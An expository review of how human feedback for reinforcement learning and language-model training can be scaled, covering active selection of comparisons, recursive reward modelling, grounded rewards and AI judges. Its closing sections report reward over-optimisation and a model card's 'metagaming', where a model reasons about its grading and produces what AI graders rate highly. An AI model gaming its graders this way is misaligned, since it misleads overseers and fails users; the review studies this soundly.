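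Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind present *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) as an answer to the limited gains that Hou and colleagues found. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion weights in four ways.

| Version | When the models update | Which answers the labeller compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all labels are in | Random pairs from the original model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels, retraining from the start on all labels so far | Random pairs from the latest policy |
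| Online | After every 64 labels | Two random answers out of 16 from the current policy |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The two answers out of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

In the online version, each batch of 64 labels first adjusts the reward model and then the policy. The policy becomes more or less likely to write an answer Y according to the signal

p − ½ + ε,

where p is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers Y to the other answer. If p is 0.7 and ε is zero, the better answer gets a signal of 0.2 and the other −0.2. The researchers call ε an affirmative nudge. With ε = 0.01, the signals become 0.21 and −0.19.

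Without the nudge, performance collapsed partway through training. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. It may work because making a poor answer less likely can make even worse text more likely, and the nudge counteracts this by slightly favouring what the policy already writes.

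The information-directed version adds 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing its number of weights by less than 5%. Each network starts from different random weights and contains a part that never changes. Their predictions tend to be similar where they have learned from labels and to differ elsewhere. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Every small network predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer one answer in a pair to the other, and the program picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

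If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, because they agree that the answers are equally good. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label shows which half is probably wrong. One example prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

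The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline version with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes partly from updating online and partly from choosing pairs. It doesn't seem to require generating more answers overall. The information-directed version generated about 32 answers per label and the offline version about four, so 20,000 labels would take about 640,000 answers and 200,000 labels about 800,000.

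The paper projects a 1,000-fold saving, with 1 million online labels matching 1 billion offline labels. This projection extrapolates from curves fitted to the measured results, and 1 billion is 5,000 times as many labels as the offline version received. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 online labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, the number of offline labels needed to match them must grow roughly as the number of online labels raised to the power 2.2. If the power were 1.8, the saving at 1 million would be about 230-fold.

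In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices compared the answers in place of people. It also judged the final answers, so if a policy had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, the results would have counted this as improvement. The tenfold reduction in labels is good evidence that the method learns a complicated set of preferences from few labels, but the figure could be different with real people.

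### Why uncertainty can be a poor guide

Christiano and colleagues were already choosing comparisons by disagreement among reward models in 2017, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random. They typically used three models, which give a much rougher estimate of uncertainty than 100 networks. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, they call the method a crude approximation and write that an agent would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the answer.

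A question can be uncertain without being useful. In a maze, a reward model may be unsure about a distant corner that no good route passes through, and a label there would not improve the agent's route. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, address this with a method called SURE. It gives each recorded step the score

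ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²),

where σ is the reward model's uncertainty about the step and ρ is higher if the step can lead to states that currently look valuable. The method asks for a label on the step with the highest score, then updates the reward model and policy before choosing again.

The table shows the share of states that needed a label for an agent to reach 95% of the performance it achieved with every state labelled.

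| Simulated task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, choosing what to label by uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random, which may help explain the mixed results from 2017. Using uncertainty helped considerably for the running robot, but SURE still needed less than a third as many labels.

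On a fourth task, with two connected rooms, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of states, or about 475 of roughly 15,000 recorded steps, while the large maze's 0.15% amounts to about 6,000 labels. Labelling every state is an easy standard to beat, since choosing states at random needed at most about 7% of the labels on the three tasks in the table.

The labels were exact rewards from the simulator, and people would find it much harder to score single moments of behaviour consistently. SURE also works only with existing recordings. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's shortfall, but one part of the bound depends only on those recordings, so no choice of labels can reduce that part.

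### Choosing comparisons for language models

Studies of language models disagree about whether choosing pairs is worthwhile. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues collected answers from 30 models and selected pairs in which one answer was likely to be much better than the other. Their method matched or beat methods that don't adapt their choices, with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. It also did better than established methods for choosing pairs under uncertainty, including one that picks the most uncertain pair.

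Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from choosing which answer pairs to label. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights with an online version of DPO. Their method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. A judge preferred the trained model's answers no more often than when prompts and pairs were chosen at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

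The source of the answers may explain much of the difference. Thirty models of different sizes produce both very good and very bad answers, so choosing pairs with a clear contrast can help a lot. Answers from a single model are more alike, so a random pair may be almost as useful for training as a selected one. Neither study used human labellers. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method, which, unlike the Google DeepMind method, did not look for disagreement among reward models.

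Their method did make training more reliable for the weakest model. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, Gemma-2B lost an average of about 10 to 12 percentage points on general ability tests when random pairs were used with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, it lost almost nothing. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models, so the extra computing time would be hard to justify for them.

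## Is human feedback that scales the right remedy?

Human feedback is a good remedy when nobody can write the goal as a program. It speeds up learning most where practice is slow or dangerous, and adds little where a simulator and a reliable check make practice easy. To keep supervising agents as they improve, people will depend on AI systems to do much of the judging, and these systems are still weak at judging work that can't be checked another way.

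The argument for scaling human feedback has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experience is expensive or unsafe to gather.
2. A person's judgement can steer an agent's exploration, or define a goal that no program captures.
3. A reward model or an AI assistant can spread each judgement over much more behaviour.
4. Human supervision can therefore keep pace with training.

People use this argument to support two different claims, that feedback makes an agent learn faster and that it makes the agent learn the right thing. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dust it picks up. A hint to look under the sofa would help it earn points sooner, but it might still learn to empty its bag onto the floor and collect the same dust again. A person could correct the goal by marking that trick as bad, but the robot might still need as much practice as before.

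### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) were mainly concerned with how to specify an agent's goal. Most useful tasks don't come with a score, so they proposed learning a reward model from a user's feedback and leaving the agent to work out how to earn the reward. They cited the weeks an agent can take to learn an Atari game as a reason why people can't give feedback on every step, which makes slow learning part of why feedback has to scale. They didn't present feedback as a way to speed up learning, though they noted that users can add hints.

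Their proposal assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed route is quick. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, unless the agent also has to explain its answer.

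Some results are too long, too technical or too slow to take effect for a person to judge alone. Recursive reward modelling uses one agent to help people judge the next. For example, a first agent might learn from human feedback to summarise plots and assess characters. A person could then use its notes to rate novels written by a second agent without reading every page. The second agent could help judge a third, and so on, with people doing a smaller share of the work each time.

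Each helper's task has to be simpler than the task it helps to judge. The helpers' checks also have to cover everything that matters, because the next agent may do anything with what they leave out. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up from one agent to the next. If each round lost 5% of the previous round's accuracy, ten rounds would lose about 40%. Leike and colleagues suggest training some agents to look for the others' mistakes. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that people would need tools to look inside the agents and reward models for signs of deception.

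More recent work focuses on the third premise. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind project that collecting labels more cleverly could eventually cut the number needed by a factor of 1,000. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) want to automate step-by-step judgements because collecting them for each new task takes so much work.

### Is experience too expensive or unsafe?

The first premise is true of most robots but not of many tasks on a computer. In the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, computing for a whole training run cost less than collecting 5,000 human answers.

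Silver and Sutton (2025) give a larger example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker judged the new proofs, which were too many for any team of people to judge.

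Agents may also need less experience than they used to. Once a leading model figures out how an unfamiliar game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more, even once it could solve such games. The models get no human feedback during the game, although their earlier training included a vast amount of human writing.

Experience in the physical world is still slow to gather. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug needs real-world trials, however well an AI system designs it. Human judgement can reduce the number of trials by helping to choose which drugs to test, but it can't replace the trials a drug still needs.

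Safety also supports the first premise, but it favours live corrections, the kind of feedback that is hardest to scale. A simulated robot that falls downstairs can start again, while a real one may break or injure someone. As Leike and colleagues point out, an agent in the real world has to learn about dangerous situations without entering them. People usually compare behaviours after they happen, so a comparison can't prevent the first accident unless the reward model has already learned to recognise the danger from other recordings. A correction can prevent it, but someone has to be watching. Systems such as UniIntervene automate some takeovers, but people then have to rely on the system to detect danger in time.

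### Does human judgement set a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton object mainly to the second premise. When an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its consequences, the agent can't discover a better strategy that the expert undervalues. They suggest that an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, while one trained on answers from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, which an agent that learns only from human opinion can't do.

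They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent that designs materials from measurements of strength. These signals remain useful after an agent surpasses its teachers, whereas the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong agent is running out. AlphaGo Zero's success without human games is the best-known support for this view. Physics World reports that Silver also argued in a Heidelberg lecture that giving AI the knowledge people already have does not explain how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

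This objection is strong when people are asked which action is best, but weaker when they judge results. Leike and colleagues say no human would have recommended AlphaGo's famous move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. An expert rating that move by itself might have marked it down, but anyone who knew the rules could see that AlphaGo won the game. Human feedback on results therefore limits an agent to what people can recognise as good, which is often well beyond what they can do themselves.

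The two sides disagree less here than their slogans suggest. Leike and colleagues want people to evaluate outcomes, and Silver and Sutton count a person's report on an outcome as a grounded reward. For example, a report from someone who has eaten a cake is better evidence of whether it tastes good than an expert's opinion of the recipe. The ceiling matters most when people can't observe the outcome in time or can't understand it, as with the effect of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

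Someone also has to choose grounded rewards. If a user wants to get fitter, an agent rewarded for steps walked might encourage the user to keep walking despite an injury. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine several signals to suit the user's goal, and that the user's reports of satisfaction could adjust the combination. A small amount of human data would then guide a large amount of independent practice, which is very close to the third premise of the argument they oppose.

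The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain how this would work, for instance which signal should take priority when two conflict. They acknowledge that correcting a reward by trial and error can't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

Some human judgement is hard to avoid in getting the goal right, even for a system that learns almost entirely from experience. It speeds up learning in a narrower set of cases, when people reward progress that the existing score misses, as they did in the driving game Enduro. Where a program can already check the result and the agent sometimes succeeds, running more attempts is usually a better use of resources than collecting more human judgements.

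### Letting AI do more of the judging

People can supervise more training with the same effort by writing down principles and having a language model apply them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a short list of written principles, then trained it on the revisions. Next, they had a model use the same principles to choose the less harmful answer in each of about 183,000 pairs, and they trained a reward model on its choices. People still made about 135,000 comparisons to choose the more helpful answer.

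AI comparisons can work about as well as human ones on familiar tasks. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested this on summaries in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). People preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI comparisons to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human comparisons. When people compared the two trained models directly, they had no clear preference. Using AI comparisons reduces the number of human labels needed, but the model being trained still has to write just as many summaries. The method also works only to the extent that the AI judge can already recognize what people want from a summary.

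Another approach keeps the decision with a person and uses AI to point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people reviewing summaries spotted about 50% more flaws when they could read a model's critiques. This is a small version of recursive reward modelling, and it relies on flaws often being easy to confirm once they are pointed out.

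Critiques can also mislead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (Nat McAleese and colleagues, 2024) trained a critic on code with bugs that people had inserted. On code with naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the critic also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than it did alone.

#### A judge for every step

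*RLAnything* goes further and has a language model rate each step an agent takes. In one experiment, the agent operates an ordinary computer, clicking and typing to complete tasks. A script written by a person checks the final result and gives an outcome O of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The judge rates each step three times as good (1) or bad (−1). The reward for a step is

R = O + S,

where S is the average of the three ratings. If the attempt succeeds and the judge rates a step good twice and bad once, that step gets 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. The same ratings in a failed attempt give about −0.67.

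The judge learns at the same time. Its reward for each rating is R multiplied by that rating, so in the successful attempt it receives 1.33 for each of the two "good" ratings and −1.33 for the "bad" one. This rewards the judge for agreeing with the outcome and with the majority of its own ratings. A third model uses the judge's comments on what went wrong to rewrite tasks that the agent solves more than 80% or less than 20% of the time.

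The table shows success rates as Wang and colleagues added each part. The agent had practised on the first group of computer tasks, but not on the types of task in the second.

| What changes during training | Practised computer tasks | New types of computer task | Text games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% | 16.1% | 39.0% |
| Agent | 48.3% | 19.8% | 51.1% |
| Agent and judge | 49.6% | 20.0% | 55.6% |
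| Agent, judge and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 60.2% |

Most of the improvement on computer tasks came from training the agent with a fixed judge. Training the judge as well added only 1.3 points on tasks the agent had practised and 0.2 points on new types of task.

Wang and colleagues then trained an agent only on the improved judge's ratings, and it did better than an agent trained only on the scripts' outcomes. This is good evidence that a learned judge can speed up training, probably because it rates every step while the scripts score only the end of an attempt. Even an unreliable judge seems to help, since this one's ratings predicted whether an attempt would succeed with only about 60% accuracy.

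It is much weaker evidence that the judge can define the goal. The judge had learned from the scripts' outcomes, and the scripts also measured the final success rates. So people still had to write a check for each task at the start, and the judge could have learned any mistakes in those checks.

The judge rates far more steps than people could. Each update on the computer tasks used 96 attempts of up to 30 steps, or as many as 2,880 steps in total. At 15 seconds per step, a person would need up to 12 hours to rate them all once, and the judge rates each step three times.

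### Where AI judges fall short of people

AI judges do worse when there is no outcome to learn from. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

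The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, and almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers agreed with the choice 77% of the time. Often no single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they picked one researcher's score at random for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where one researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

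Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this benchmark, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, though, the benchmark can't reliably rank models.

The human figure of 77% also depends on discussion and on selecting the clearest cases. Without either, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only cases with large differences in score raised it further. Expert judgement on research is therefore noisy unless people spend time on it, which limits how much a reward model could learn from quick ratings.

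A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and thought both they and the models needed more time and resources to reach a considered view. The models also could not discuss their choices. They did better on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, where Fable 5 scored 69%. When both proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to focus too much on how directly each one answered it.

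Models look much stronger when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, though he mentions serious criticisms of the benchmark and a possible leak of its contents.

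Studies in other fields suggest the same. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but differed greatly in their specific approaches. The comparison fairly tests whether models share researchers' taste, but a proposal nobody pursued could still have been good.

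### Can supervision keep up?

AI judges can clearly supply enough feedback for training. Maintaining the quality of that feedback is harder because of over-optimisation, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors. Leike and colleagues call this possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. Fresh human feedback during training helps only if people can still recognise when the model is exploiting such errors.

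Current language models give some reason for concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Adding more AI judges could make this worse if they share the same blind spots.

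The economic case for scaling human feedback could change if AI judgement improves. Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to these harder-to-check ones. He acknowledges that research taste may be improving more slowly than most abilities.

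Measuring how often an AI judge agrees with experts can't show when it has become better than they are. On a test like *TASTE*, a better judge would lose points wherever it was right and the experts were wrong. To show that its choices were better, someone would have to carry out the competing proposals and compare the results, which takes the experience that good judgement is supposed to save.
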